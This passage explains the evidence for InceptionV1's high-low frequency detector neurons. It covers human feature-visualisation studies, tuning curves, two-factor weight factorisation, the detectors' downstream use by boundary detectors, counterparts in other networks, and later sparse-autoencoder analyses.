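A person has to work out what a neuron's images have in common, whether they are optimised images or photographs. Borowski and colleagues measured how well people do this, again with InceptionV1. For each of 45 neurons from mixed3a upwards, a participant saw nine images that excite the neuron strongly and nine that excite it least. The participant then had to pick which of two new photographs also excites it strongly. The reference images were optimised with the method of *Feature Visualization* in some trials and were photographs in others.

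With optimised images, the ten participants were right 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With photographs, they were right 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster on average. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72% of the time with optimised images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople, and participants did only slightly better on neurons chosen for their clear visualisations than on neurons chosen at random.

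The comparison favours photographs in one way, since the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. A more serious limitation is that the two test photographs came from opposite ends of the neuron's range, which made the task as easy as possible. The experiment shows that people can often recognise what excites a neuron strongly, but not that they can tell which of several things in a picture is responsible.

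In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this harder skill. They took a photograph that strongly excites a neuron and made two copies, each with a 90 by 90 pixel square hidden in a different place. Participants had to choose the copy that excites the neuron more. This requires some idea of which part of the picture matters. Proponents of optimised images had claimed that they are particularly helpful for this, because optimisation separates what causes the neuron to respond from what merely appears alongside it.

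The study included more than 12,000 trials with 323 online workers and two experts. The workers were right 60% of the time without reference images and 67% of the time with optimised images. Their accuracy was within a percentage point of 67% with photographs, a mixture of photographs and optimised images, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch.

Neither experiment provides much evidence about early neurons in particular, because both used a neuron's average response over the whole picture, and a hidden square of 90 pixels is about twice as wide as the receptive field of a high-low frequency detector. They do weaken the idea that anyone can see what causes a neuron's response by looking at an optimised image. Newer networks have the same problem. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) compared a range of vision models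 in similar experiments, and neither larger models nor larger datasets made single neurons easier to interpret.

### Tuning curves

Researchers know everything that is in a stimulus they have drawn, so they don't have to guess which part of it matters. A tuning curve plots a neuron's response as one property of the stimulus changes. Neuroscientists have long used tuning curves to study cells in the visual system.

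Schubert and colleagues drew images that were finely patterned on one half and coarsely patterned on the other. They varied the angle of the whole pattern and the ratio between the two frequencies. A simple image of this type, with black as 0 and white as 1, follows the formula

$$I(x,y) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos(2\pi\, r f u) & \text{if } u < 0 \\[4pt] \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cos(2\pi f u) & \text{if } u \ge 0 \end{cases} \qquad u = x\cos\theta + y\sin\theta$$

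Here $x$ and $y$ are distances from the centre of the image, and $u$ is the distance from a line through the centre, negative on one side and positive on the other. The angle $\theta$ turns the line, $f$ is the lower frequency, and $r$ is the ratio of the higher to the lower. With $\theta = 0$, $f = 1/16$ and $r = 4$, the stripes repeat every 4 pixels in the left half and every 16 in the right half.

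Both cosines equal 1 on the dividing line, so brightness doesn't jump there. The two sides also have the same contrast and, over whole stripes, the same average brightness. Setting $r = 1$ makes the two sides identical and provides a control, since there is then no frequency difference for a detector of frequency contrast to respond to.

Schubert and colleagues plotted each neuron's response across a grid of angles and ratios. They varied the ratio partly to check that the result for angle did not depend on one choice of frequencies. Each neuron responded clearly to a limited range of angles, and together the fifteen covered the full 360 degrees. As the pattern turns, different neurons respond most strongly.

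Testing the full 360 degrees matters because turning the pattern in the formula by 180 degrees swaps the fine and coarse sides but leaves the stripes running in the same direction. A neuron that only detected stripes at a certain angle would respond about equally to both versions, so its tuning curve would have two peaks half a turn apart. A neuron that responds most strongly in a single limited range must be sensitive to which side has the fine pattern, as expected of a high-low frequency detector.

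The tuning curves also address several doubts about the other images. The neurons responded to patterns with no object, background or lens blur, so they do not need these features, which accompany frequency contrast in photographs. The responses are numbers, so nobody has to judge by eye what a set of pictures has in common. The grid also includes patterns at angles to which a given neuron should hardly respond, so it covers some of the range between the extremes, which an optimised image does not show.

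The detectors might instead respond to a difference in contrast. The fine side of a photograph usually has more contrast than the smooth side, so a neuron that compared contrast would pick out many of the same crops. If the neuron still responded to patterns with equal contrast on both sides, as in the formula, that would rule out this explanation. The most direct test would use a pattern with the same frequency throughout, but with high contrast on one side and low contrast on the other. Schubert and colleagues report no such test, and the conclusion they draw from the grid concerns angle, not how the response changes with the frequency ratio. They did separately measure how the two groups of earlier neurons that feed the detectors respond to frequency, which belongs with the evidence from the weights.

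Cammarata and colleagues suspected that their curve detectors might respond to any shape at the right angle. To test this rival explanation, they drew sharp corners as well as curves, then rounded the corners step by step. The response grew as the corners became more like curves. They also found that barely visible changes in a drawn curve could shift the response by several standard deviations. Responses that vary smoothly across a coarse grid may therefore still change abruptly between its points. Nobody has published a comparable check for the high-low frequency detectors.

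A tuning curve covers only the properties that the experimenter varies. *Tuning landscapes of the ventral stream* (Wang and Ponce, 2022) treats the classic tuning curves of neuroscience as slices through a landscape with many more dimensions. Stripe patterns that vary in two properties are a small slice of all possible 43-pixel patches. Testing only these patterns would not reveal a response to a second stimulus unrelated to frequency or, if the patterns were grey, the slight preference for green and magenta.

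Choosing the slice also depends on having the right idea beforehand. *Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (2020) points out that researchers had found tuning dimensions by hand, including the angle of curves and, in mixed4c, the blur of foliage. For the high-low frequency detectors, the idea of varying frequency on two sides came from looking at optimised images and photographs. Testing the neurons with stripes could have shown that this idea was wrong, for instance if they had not responded or had responded at every angle, but someone who had planned to test only edges and curves could not have got the idea this way.

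## Evidence from the weights: how the detectors are built and used

Tests with images cover only the images tried, whereas the weights apply to any image, because a neuron's response depends only on its inputs, weights and constant. Schubert and colleagues therefore also examined how the network builds the fifteen detectors from neurons in conv2d2, the layer before, and how neurons in mixed3b, the layer after, use the detectors' responses. If the label is right, the incoming weights should combine the earlier neurons' responses in a way that detects a change in frequency.

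A weight means little without knowing what the neuron at the other end responds to. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares a network's weights to the instructions of a compiled program, and feature visualisations to names a reader gives its variables. The evidence from the weights therefore depends partly on the evidence from images, since misidentifying what a neuron in conv2d2 responds to would lead to a wrong account of the circuit. The weights still provide more information than neuroscientists usually have, because a map of the connections in a brain shows which cells connect, but not whether a connection excites or inhibits, or how strongly.

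### Where the direction comes from

Each detector has a direction, which runs from its fine side to its coarse side. Schubert and colleagues considered two ways the network could produce it. Conv2d2 might already contain neurons that respond to a change from fine to coarse in a particular direction. The detectors would then refine their responses or, in the extreme case, pass them on unchanged. Alternatively, conv2d2 might contain only neurons that respond to fine or coarse texture and have no direction. The detectors' weights would then create the direction by being positive for fine texture on one side of the window and negative for it on the other.

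The article calls these the "Equivariant→Equivariant" and "Invariant→Equivariant" hypotheses. A neuron is invariant to rotation if turning the image leaves its response unchanged. A family of neurons is equivariant if turning the image moves the response from one member to another, as happened with the fifteen detectors when the striped test patterns were rotated.

The hypotheses predict different weights. If the inputs already have a direction, a detector for left-right changes and a detector for top-bottom changes should draw on different neurons in conv2d2. If the inputs have no direction, both detectors should draw on the same neurons, with one detector's pattern of weights rotated 90 degrees from the other's.

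The weights are consistent with high-low frequency detectors being built from undirected inputs. Most of the conv2d2 neurons that connect to mixed3a 110 fall roughly into two groups. One group excites mixed3a 110 on the left of its window and inhibits it on the right, and the other does the reverse. Schubert and colleagues found the same arrangement at other angles in the other high-low frequency detectors, and were surprised that the two groups contained the same neurons each time. One group seems to respond to fine textures in general and the other to coarse ones.

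Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe this in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* as probably the simplest kind of circuit that produces rotated copies of a feature, because only the weight pattern rotates. They find a similar circuit behind the detectors of black-and-white versus colour, which combine one group of neurons for colour with another for its absence. By contrast, each curve detector they picked out in mixed3b is excited by the earlier curve detector at its own angle and inhibited by the one at the opposite angle, so the inputs change from one detector to the next. If the high-low frequency detectors had developed from directed inputs, their weights should look more like those of the curve detectors.

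One input neuron, conv2d2 181, already has some spatial structure because it responds to different textures on the two sides of its receptive field. If the detector mixed3a 70 used that structure, its weights from conv2d2 181 should form a solid positive stripe down the middle of the window, where the two textures meet. Schubert and colleagues found instead that the weights resemble those from the fine-texture neurons, perhaps with a slight positive bias overall. They suggest that conv2d2 181 may respond more strongly to fine patterns, which would explain why it belongs to that group. Showing the neuron uniform fine and coarse textures would test this guess.

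### Splitting the weights into two factors

Sorting weights into groups by eye carries the same risk as sorting pictures by eye, so Schubert and colleagues used a standard mathematical procedure to check whether the two groups were real.

They first had to deal with the two-step path from conv2d2 to the detectors. The condensed neurons between the 1 by 1 and the 3 by 3 convolution are hard to interpret because each squeezes together many different inputs, so the team multiplied the two sets of weights to get a single set that skips the condensed step. If $A_{c,m}$ is the weight from conv2d2 neuron $c$ to condensed neuron $m$, and $B_{m,p}$ is the weight from that condensed neuron to the detector at position $p$ of the window, then

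$$W_{c,p} = \sum_m A_{c,m}\,B_{m,p}$$

The Circuits articles call the results expanded weights. With 192 neurons and nine positions, each detector has 1,728 of them.

The procedure is a one-sided non-negative matrix factorisation. It looks for a few patterns that, added together in different amounts, come close to the full set of weights. With two factors, the approximation for detector $d$ is

$$W^{(d)}_{c,p} \approx h_c\,u^{(d)}_p + l_c\,v^{(d)}_p, \qquad h_c \ge 0,\quad l_c \ge 0$$

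The numbers $h_c$ and $l_c$, called loadings, measure how strongly neuron $c$ belongs to each factor, and they are the same for every detector. The patterns $u^{(d)}$ and $v^{(d)}$ give the weight of each factor at each position of the window, and they differ from detector to detector. The factorisation is "one-sided" because the loadings cannot be negative, while the patterns can have either sign.

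A simple invented example is a detector with a window of three positions and four input neurons. Neurons A and B respond to fine texture, and C and D respond to coarse texture.

| Input | Weights (left, middle, right) | Loading $h$ | Loading $l$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2, 0, −2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | +1, 0, −1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | −1, 0, +1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | −3, 0, +3 | 0 | 3 |

The patterns $u = (+1, 0, -1)$ and $v = (-1, 0, +1)$ reproduce the table exactly. The weight from D on the right, for example, is 0 × (−1) + 3 × (+1) = 3. A detector facing the other way would have the same loadings, with the signs in both patterns reversed.

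Real weights fit only approximately. Schubert and colleagues show the factorisation for six of the detectors, which have 10,368 expanded weights in total. Two factors approximate these with 384 loadings and 108 pattern values, less than a twentieth as many numbers.

The procedure finds two factors partly because it bans negative loadings, which forces neurons that push in opposite directions into separate factors. If negative loadings were allowed, a single factor with loadings of 2, 1, −1 and −3 and the pattern (+1, 0, −1) would fit the table just as well. But the procedure uses no information about images, so it can't be the reason that the neurons in one factor respond to fine texture and those in the other to coarse texture.

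### What the two factors respond to

Schubert and colleagues call the two groups the HF-factor and the LF-factor, for high and low frequency. The five largest loadings on the HF-factor are 0.93, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.55, and those on the LF-factor are 0.44, 0.41, 0.38, 0.36 and 0.34. Each factor therefore combines several neurons. The HF-factor's larger loadings do not mean that it matters more, because doubling all of a factor's loadings and halving its pattern leaves the weights the same. The team also computed expanded weights from conv2d1, one layer further back, and again found an HF-factor and an LF-factor, with several neurons contributing substantially to each.

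A program can optimise an image for a weighted group of neurons just as it can for a single neuron. The image for the HF-factor showed a generic fine texture, and the image for the LF-factor showed a generic coarse one. This left open whether the factors respond to high and low frequencies in general or only to a few particular patterns.

The team again drew test images, this time varying the frequency and the angle. Each image contained a single frequency, because the factors don't detect a dividing line. The angle had little effect on either factor's response. Some effect was unavoidable, because the test pattern consisted of waves at right angles to each other and so changed a little as it turned. Averaged over all angles, the HF-factor responded to high frequencies and the LF-factor to low ones, as predicted.

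This result is further evidence, separate from the weights, for the hypothesis that the inputs are undirected, since directed inputs would have made the responses depend on the angle. It applies to each factor as a whole, so an individual neuron in the HF-factor could still prefer fine vertical lines as long as another neuron in the factor prefers fine horizontal ones.

The spatial patterns complete the account. Wherever the HF-factor excites a detector, the LF-factor inhibits it, and the reverse, so that the two patterns are close to mirror images. Schubert and colleagues also noticed that the weights down each column rise and fall in the proportions 1, 2, 1. This resembles the Sobel filter, a standard tool for finding edges in pictures:

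$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 2 & 0 & -2 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Sobel filter finds places where a picture is brighter on the left than on the right. When it is applied to a map of the amount of fine texture at each position, it finds places where the texture is finer on the left. A high-low frequency detector is thus much like an ordinary edge detector that works on maps of texture instead of pixels.

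### The calculation on a small example

Suppose a detector has a window of three positions. Its HF weights are (+1, 0, −1), its LF weights are (−1, 0, +1), and its constant is zero. If $F_p$ and $G_p$ are the activities of the HF-factor and the LF-factor at position $p$, the response is

$$a = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_p \big(u_p F_p + v_p G_p\big)\Big)$$

The activities below are invented, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last two rows assume that a factor's activity is proportional to the pattern's contrast.

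| Image patch | HF activity | LF activity | Total | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine left, coarse right | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0.5, 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Coarse left, fine right | 0, 0.5, 1 | 1, 0.5, 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Fine throughout | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coarse throughout | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fine left, blank right | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine throughout, contrast fading to the right | 1, 0.6, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
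| Coarse throughout, contrast fading to the right | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0.6, 0.2 | −0.8 | 0 |

In the top row, fine texture on the left and coarse texture on the right each contribute 1. In the mirror image, both contributions are negative, and the ReLU turns the total of −2 into zero. Uniform textures give zero because the contributions from the two sides cancel. The calculation doesn't depend on object boundaries, so the detector responds as readily to a watermark as to a microphone.

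The rows with fading contrast help address a question the striped test patterns left open, which is whether the detectors actually compare contrast. A neuron that compared only contrast would respond the same way to fine and coarse patterns, but the neuron in the example responds when a fine pattern fades to the right and does not respond when a coarse one does. If the real weights work as in the example, the detectors are not simply contrast detectors, but a fine texture that fades should still excite them somewhat, even though its frequency stays the same. The label "high-low frequency detector" would then be a good summary but slightly too narrow. Anyone with the network could check this with two sets of striped images.

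### How the next layer uses the detectors

A later neuron often has to detect a change in texture regardless of its polarity, meaning which side is finer. If P is the detector above and Q is its mirror image, a patch with fine texture on the left gives P = 2 and Q = 0, and the opposite patch gives P = 0 and Q = 2. A neuron in the next layer with a weight of +1 from each therefore responds with 2 to both patches and with 0 to uniform texture.

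The ReLU makes this possible. Without it, P and Q would always have opposite values, such as 2 and −2, so their sum would be zero. The network therefore needs separate detectors for the two polarities even if it only uses the fact that there is a change. The edge detectors in conv2d1 merge opposite cases in the same way.

The boundary detector mixed3b 345 works roughly like this imaginary neuron. Schubert and colleagues found that it has a vertical line of positive weights from high-low frequency detectors that respond to a change across a vertical line, whichever side has the higher frequency. Edge detectors, colour contrast detectors and neurons that respond to the ends of lines also excite it. The team calls such neurons object boundary detectors. They signal where one object ends and another begins, or where a foreground object gives way to the background. An edge detector cannot do this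 reliably, because a zebra has many edges inside its outline. A change in texture doesn't prove there is a boundary either, as in the watermark example, but a boundary is more likely where an edge, a change of colour and a change of texture occur together.

The same arrangement appears in three other object boundary detectors, mixed3b 376, 368 and 151. When Schubert and colleagues grouped the high-low frequency detectors by orientation and ignored polarity, the weights within each group were very similar. This supports the label, because the border between an object and its background is a border whichever of the two is in focus, so a neuron that detects borders should weight both polarities similarly.

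Negative weights are also useful. If the texture changes across a vertical line, whatever is on the left probably does not continue on the right. The detectors of that change should therefore inhibit a neuron that responds to something continuing across the line. Schubert and colleagues find this in mixed3b 314, a double boundary detector. The high-low frequency detectors excite it where a boundary should be and inhibit it where the object should continue without one.

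To find out which neurons rely most on the family, the team ranked the neurons of mixed3b by the overall size of their weights from it. The measure for neuron $j$ is the square root of the sum of its squared weights over all the detectors $d$ and positions $p$:

$$\lVert w_j\rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{d}\sum_{p} w_{j,d,p}^2}$$

Eight of the top 20 neurons help detect boundaries of some kind. The others include neurons for bumps and hollows, shapes resembling lines and curves, and textures. One of these, mixed3b 276, responds to one texture surrounded by another and also relies heavily on other inputs.

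Schubert and colleagues call boundary detection "by far the primary downstream contribution" of the family. Finding eight boundary detectors among 20 neurons is less decisive than that suggests, because its significance depends on how common boundary detectors are in the layer. If one neuron in ten detected boundaries, a random 20 would contain about two, and eight would be a strong concentration. The measure also counts excitation and inhibition alike, and a large weight has little effect if its input is rarely active. The detailed wiring of the four boundary detectors is better evidence because it shows how they use the signal.

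### What the expanded weights leave out

Multiplying the weights of two steps ignores the ReLU between them, as Olah and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a condensed neuron has a weight of +1 from a fine-texture neuron and −1 from a coarse-texture neuron, and the detector's weight from the condensed neuron is +1 on the left. The expanded weight from coarse texture on the left is then −1, which implies that it inhibits the detector. But if the left side contains only coarse texture, the condensed neuron's total is −1, the ReLU turns it into zero, and no inhibition reaches the detector. Some of the inhibition in the spatial patterns may therefore be weaker than it looks, or absent. The detectors' tuning curves avoid this problem because they come from the complete network, including every ReLU. They confirm that each detector is selective for direction, though not that its individual expanded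 weights are accurate.

Over longer paths, expanded weights can miss an effect entirely. *Visualizing Weights* gives the example of mixed3b 345, a boundary detector. Fine texture on the left of a vertical line excites the detectors of one polarity and inhibits those of the other, and mixed3b 345 has positive weights from both. In terms of the small example, the path through P contributes +1 and the path through Q contributes −1, so the expanded weight is zero. Someone who looked only at the expanded weights between conv2d2 and mixed3b would conclude that conv2d2 89 hardly affects the boundary detector, but it can have a strong effect in either direction, depending on the rest of the patch. Voss and colleagues suggest looking for the largest effect that one neuron can have on another in any image, or measuring the effect on many particular images, but leave both to later work.

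Factorising can mislead in a related way. According to the article, when the basic method is applied to a boundary detector, a single factor contains high-low frequency detectors of both polarities, which makes it hard to analyse. Factors are easiest to trust when each contains one kind of neuron, as appears to be the case for the high-low frequency detectors.

Schubert and colleagues also caution that the two factors may come out so clearly partly because the condensing step has much the same structure as the factorisation. Both describe many inputs through a smaller number of shared groups. But the condensing step cannot be the whole explanation. It has 96 neurons in this branch in the design that Szegedy and colleagues published, so it does not force the weights into two groups. Schubert and colleagues also found similar factors in networks without such a step.

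The small weights are a more serious gap. Researchers usually study the largest weights and leave the many small ones unexamined, and Voss and colleagues write that they do not know how much those matter. A hundred weights of 0.02, each on an input with a response of 1, add up to 2, which equals the strongest response in the example. Neither article states how closely the two factors reproduce the detectors' real weights. If the factors account for only 60% of the variation in those weights, the remainder could easily include a second function, but at 95% there would be little room for one.

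The weights therefore narrow down what else might excite these neurons, but do not settle it. The strongest inputs all relate to frequency, so a hidden second function would have to come from many weak inputs or from strong inputs that also respond to something else. A method from *Curve Detectors* could narrow the possibilities further. Because a neuron adds up its weighted inputs, multiplying each input by its weight shows exactly how much it contributed to the response to a given photograph. Cammarata and colleagues used this method to find the faint curves they had overlooked. For the high-low frequency detectors, the same calculation would show whether the two factors also produce the weak responses.

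### Tests that change the network

Olah and colleagues wrote that a person who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. They regarded this as a strength of studying circuits, since such predictions can be proven wrong.

The team met the standard most fully with the curve detectors. In his 2020 talk, Olah described a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers to build curve detectors. The researchers chose these weights from their understanding of the natural circuit, without training. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) then compared the responses of both sets of neurons to drawn curves and reported that the artificial ones approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. A wrong account of the circuit would have been unlikely to produce working curve detectors.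 But the comparison covers only stimuli that the researchers drew, so the natural neurons may do other things too.

Olah and colleagues listed seven kinds of argument for the curve detectors, the last of which was a handwritten circuit, and wrote that with some tweaking all seven could be used for the high-low frequency detectors. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* contains some version of the first six. It does not report a handwritten circuit, an edit to the weights, or an ablation, in which researchers silence neurons and observe what changes. Nobody appears to have published any of these for these detectors since.

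These tests would be fairly easy to run. One could replace a detector's expanded weights with their two-factor approximation, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and compare the responses on a large sample of photographs. Close agreement would show that the small weights and the skipped ReLU matter little. One could also rotate a detector's 3 by 3 pattern of weights by 90 degrees. If its inputs have no direction of their own, its preferred angle should also rotate by 90 degrees; otherwise, the altered neuron should respond weakly or erratically.

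Silencing all fifteen high-low frequency detectors would test whether the next layer uses them as one cue among several for finding object boundaries. If it does, boundary detectors such as mixed3b 345 should respond less at borders where only the texture changes, and almost as before where there is also a strong edge or a change of colour. A general drop in the boundary detectors' responses would mean that the high-low frequency detectors do something other than supply one cue among several.

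The same experiment would show whether the detectors matter for classifying photographs. Their orderly connections are indirect evidence that they do, since training works by reducing the error and a family of fifteen neurons connected this way probably helped at some point. But the effect could be anywhere from large to negligible. Edges and colours mark many of the same boundaries, so the network might recognise a microphone almost as well without the change in texture. A fair test would also silence other sets of fifteen neurons from mixed3a, because losing any fifteen might reduce accuracy somewhat.

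*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* reports experiments of this general type on AlexNet. An algorithm scores every connection by its contribution to the network's output for one category and removes the connections with the lowest scores. For the median category, 5% of the connections were enough to keep 85% of the original score on a measure of how well the reduced circuit can stand in for the full one. The same procedure, applied to InceptionV1, could show which categories, if any, depend on the high-low frequency detectors.

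Removing connections can also reveal that a neuron with one label uses different circuits for different inputs. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) examined an AlexNet neuron that appears to detect concentric circles, and reduced its circuit to the part needed for each of two test images. The two reduced circuits responded to different rotations and shared less than a tenth of their kernels, the small squares of weights. The factorisation suggests that a high-low frequency detector relies on the same two groups of inputs for every image, but only an experiment that removes the other inputs would show whether those groups are enough.

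Olah and colleagues called the detectors a "useful visual feature". The outgoing weights support this in that later neurons use the signal sensibly. The weights do not show how many photographs InceptionV1 would misclassify without it, and nobody has measured that.

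## Evidence from other networks and from later re-analysis

The images and weights discussed so far all come from one trained network. Training starts from random weights, so the fifteen detectors could be an accident of a single run or of InceptionV1's design. That becomes unlikely if similar neurons form in other networks. Researchers have also re-analyzed InceptionV1 with methods that look for features in combinations of neurons. Their results raise the question of whether each of the fifteen neurons represents a separate feature.

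### Counterparts in other networks

In 2020, Olah and colleagues showed pictures of the first counterparts, which were neurons from three other image classifiers: AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They added that a couple of low-level features also seemed to form in InceptionV3, in networks trained on Places365 (a collection of scene photographs), and repeatedly in plain convolutional networks trained on ImageNet.

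A year later, *High-Low Frequency Detectors* paired neurons from AlexNet, InceptionV4 and ResNetV2-50 with their closest matches in InceptionV1. Each match is between individual neurons, which matters because a researcher who can freely combine hundreds of neurons can imitate many features that the network does not represent separately. According to the article, each network has its own family of detectors that together cover the full 360 degrees, although the angles differ. In an AlexNet trained on Places, Schubert and colleagues found three "candidate" detectors, one for left-right changes and two for vertical changes of opposite polarity.

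They also repeated the factorisation of the weights in three other networks. In each, one factor's optimised image showed fine texture and the other's showed coarse texture, and the two factors' spatial patterns were close to mirror images.

| Network | Example neurons | Depth of their layer | HF-factor and LF-factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2020 and 2021 | 29% | Found |
| ResNetV2-50 | 2020 and 2021 | 29% | Found |
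| InceptionV4 | 2021 | 33% | Not reported |
| VGG19 | 2020 | Not reported | Not reported |
| InceptionV3 | Not shown | Not reported | Found |
| AlexNet (Places) | Three candidates, 2021 | Not reported | Not reported |

Depth here means the number of the layer divided by the total number of layers. InceptionV1's detectors are in mixed3a, the fourth of twelve layers if we count three plain convolutions and nine mixed layers, so their depth is 33%. Schubert and colleagues were struck by how closely the networks agree, but the measure is coarse. The layers on either side of mixed3a are at 25% and 42%, so a spread of four percentage points is less than one layer. The agreement does show that the detectors form early in each network, as one would expect of neurons that need only fine and coarse texture as input.

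### How much the counterparts prove

Schubert and colleagues knew what they were looking for when they examined the other networks, and a layer with hundreds of neurons offers many chances to find something similar. They reported no measure of how well the pairs match, and they did not state how many neurons they inspected, how many they rejected, or whether they searched any network without success. Their findings in a handful of well-known networks suggest, but do not establish, their conclusion that the detectors "seem to be the rule".

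Olah and colleagues had been more cautious in 2020. They called their evidence for universality "anecdotal" and said they had not compared networks enough to give confident answers. They also explained that a simple match statistic would not establish universality, because two neurons can respond to nearly the same photographs while detecting different things, such as fur texture and dog bodies. A rigorous test would have to characterise a feature in each network separately and then show that similar weights connect it to similar features in neighbouring layers.

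The factors partly meet this standard. Someone searching for lookalikes could easily find a neuron whose optimised image has a fine side and a coarse side, but a whole family of lookalikes would be much less likely to also get its input from an HF-factor and an LF-factor with mirror-image patterns. AlexNet and ResNetV2-50 are the best-supported cases because they have both matching neurons and matching factors. For these two networks, though, the article identifies the factors by their optimised images and doesn't report measurements of their response to frequency, which it does for InceptionV1.

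The networks are also less independent than their different designs suggest, because most of them learned from the same ImageNet photographs. The Places dataset has different subjects, but its images are also photographs, and many presumably show sharp objects in front of blurred backgrounds. The replication is therefore better evidence that training on photographs favours these detectors than that neural networks in general develop them. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that a synthetic dataset might not produce them. Training the same network on rendered scenes, once with everything in focus and once with realistic blur, would show how much the detectors depend on blur.

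Longon (2025), in *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, searched more systematically, though for a different property. He looked for neurons that respond to a pattern at more than one size, applying two numerical criteria to every channel in most of the network's blocks. Six channels passed in block 1.1, two in block 2.0, 23 in block 2.1 and 46 in block 3.1, and none passed in the other blocks he tested. Because the criteria were fixed, the blocks where no channels passed are as informative as the others. A similar search for high-low frequency detectors could test every neuron on the striped patterns and count those that respond in a single limited range of angles.

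### A possible sighting in a vision transformer

Reports of high-low frequency detectors in newer networks are hard to find. Longon cites the detectors as an earlier discovery but does not report any in ResNet18. Bozoukov studied InceptionV1, but only layers after mixed3b.

The closest thing to a later observation of these features comes from DINOv2, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and repeatedly mixes information between them instead of sliding small windows of weights across the image. DINOv2 also learned without labels, so it wasn't trained to sort photographs into categories. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) extracted 32,000 visual concepts from its activity and examined which ones matter for three tasks. For each task, they used a simple readout that predicts the answer from the concepts, and scored each concept by multiplying its average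 activity by its weight in the readout.

The concepts that matter for estimating depth fall into three families of cues. They include concepts for local frequency transitions, for which the paper cites Schubert and colleagues. A link with depth makes sense because the out-of-focus part of a photograph is usually at a different distance from the sharp part. Schubert and colleagues had already mentioned that blur can act as a depth cue in virtual reality.

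If these concepts respond to fine detail on one particular side, they would be the best evidence so far that the feature doesn't depend on convolution or on labelled categories, but if they respond to any patch that mixes fine and coarse detail, they are only loosely related to the fifteen neurons. Rotating a striped pattern across the image and recording each concept's response would show which is true.

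### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

The DINOv2 concepts are features found with a sparse autoencoder, not individual neurons. This method is part of a general move away from studying neurons one at a time, which can miss features in superposition.

A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activity at one position, a list of numbers $x$, and converts it into the activities $f_i$ of a larger set of features. It then tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

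$$f(x) = \max(0,\; W x + c), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern of activity across the neurons, called a direction. $W$ contains the weights of the first step, and $b$ and $c$ are constants. A training program adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding $x$. The second penalizes total feature activity, which pushes the autoencoder to represent each $x$ with few features. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them.

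In the earlier example of superposition, where neuron A responds to terriers and cars and neuron B to spaniels and cars, a car produces the activity (1, 1). The autoencoder could rebuild this as a terrier, (1, 0), plus a spaniel, (0, 1), for a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. It could also use a single car feature with the direction (1, 1), for a penalty of about 1.41, the length of that vector. Both options rebuild the activity exactly, but the car feature has the lower penalty, so training favours it, even though neither neuron responds only to cars.

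### What the autoencoders found in InceptionV1

Gorton trained autoencoders on the first five layers of InceptionV1, which the Clarity team had also surveyed. She started with the curve detectors, the family that researchers had studied most closely. She tested the autoencoders' features on drawn curves like those Cammarata and colleagues had used. Some features closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to curves at angles where no single neuron did.

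She also examined mixed3b 359, a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the method, so she trained two more autoencoders with larger values of $\lambda$. The combined feature grew weaker and the two single-orientation features grew stronger, as she would expect if the network represents two separate curves. But the experiment also shows that the features found depend partly on $\lambda$, which the researcher chooses.

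Another of her examples is mixed3b 376, an object boundary detector that takes input from the high-low frequency detectors. Gorton notes that it responds more strongly to boundaries with fur on one side, and her autoencoder appears to split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one, both at the same angle. The original label was therefore correct but incomplete. Because fur is a fine texture, the high-low frequency detectors could plausibly contribute to both features. Tracing the weights into each feature would show whether they do.

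Gorton reports nothing about the high-low frequency family, although her method covered it. In mixed3a she used only the branch with 3 by 3 windows, which contains the detectors, and gave the autoencoder eight features for each of the branch's 128 neurons, or 1,024 in total. Some of these features may well respond to changes in frequency at angles between those of the fifteen neurons, or split a detector into several more specific features. She presents her results as examples and does not claim to have tested how general they are.

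She later found that restricting the autoencoder to one branch is also a limitation. When she trained on all branches of mixed3b, many features seemed to draw on neurons from several of them. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch with 5 by 5 windows. An autoencoder trained only on the 3 by 3 branch of mixed3a could therefore miss part of a frequency feature if neurons in other branches contribute to it.

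*Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) looked for whole families of features at once. The method rotates each photograph in 16 steps, does the same with its mirror image, and records the layer's activity at the matching point in all 32 versions. A modified autoencoder then learns to predict all 32 sets of activity from the unrotated one. This gives each feature a record of how it changes when the image turns, which a program can use to group features that are rotated or mirrored copies of one another. The groups largely matched the families the Clarity team had sorted by hand, and were more distinct than the groups from an ordinary autoencoder.

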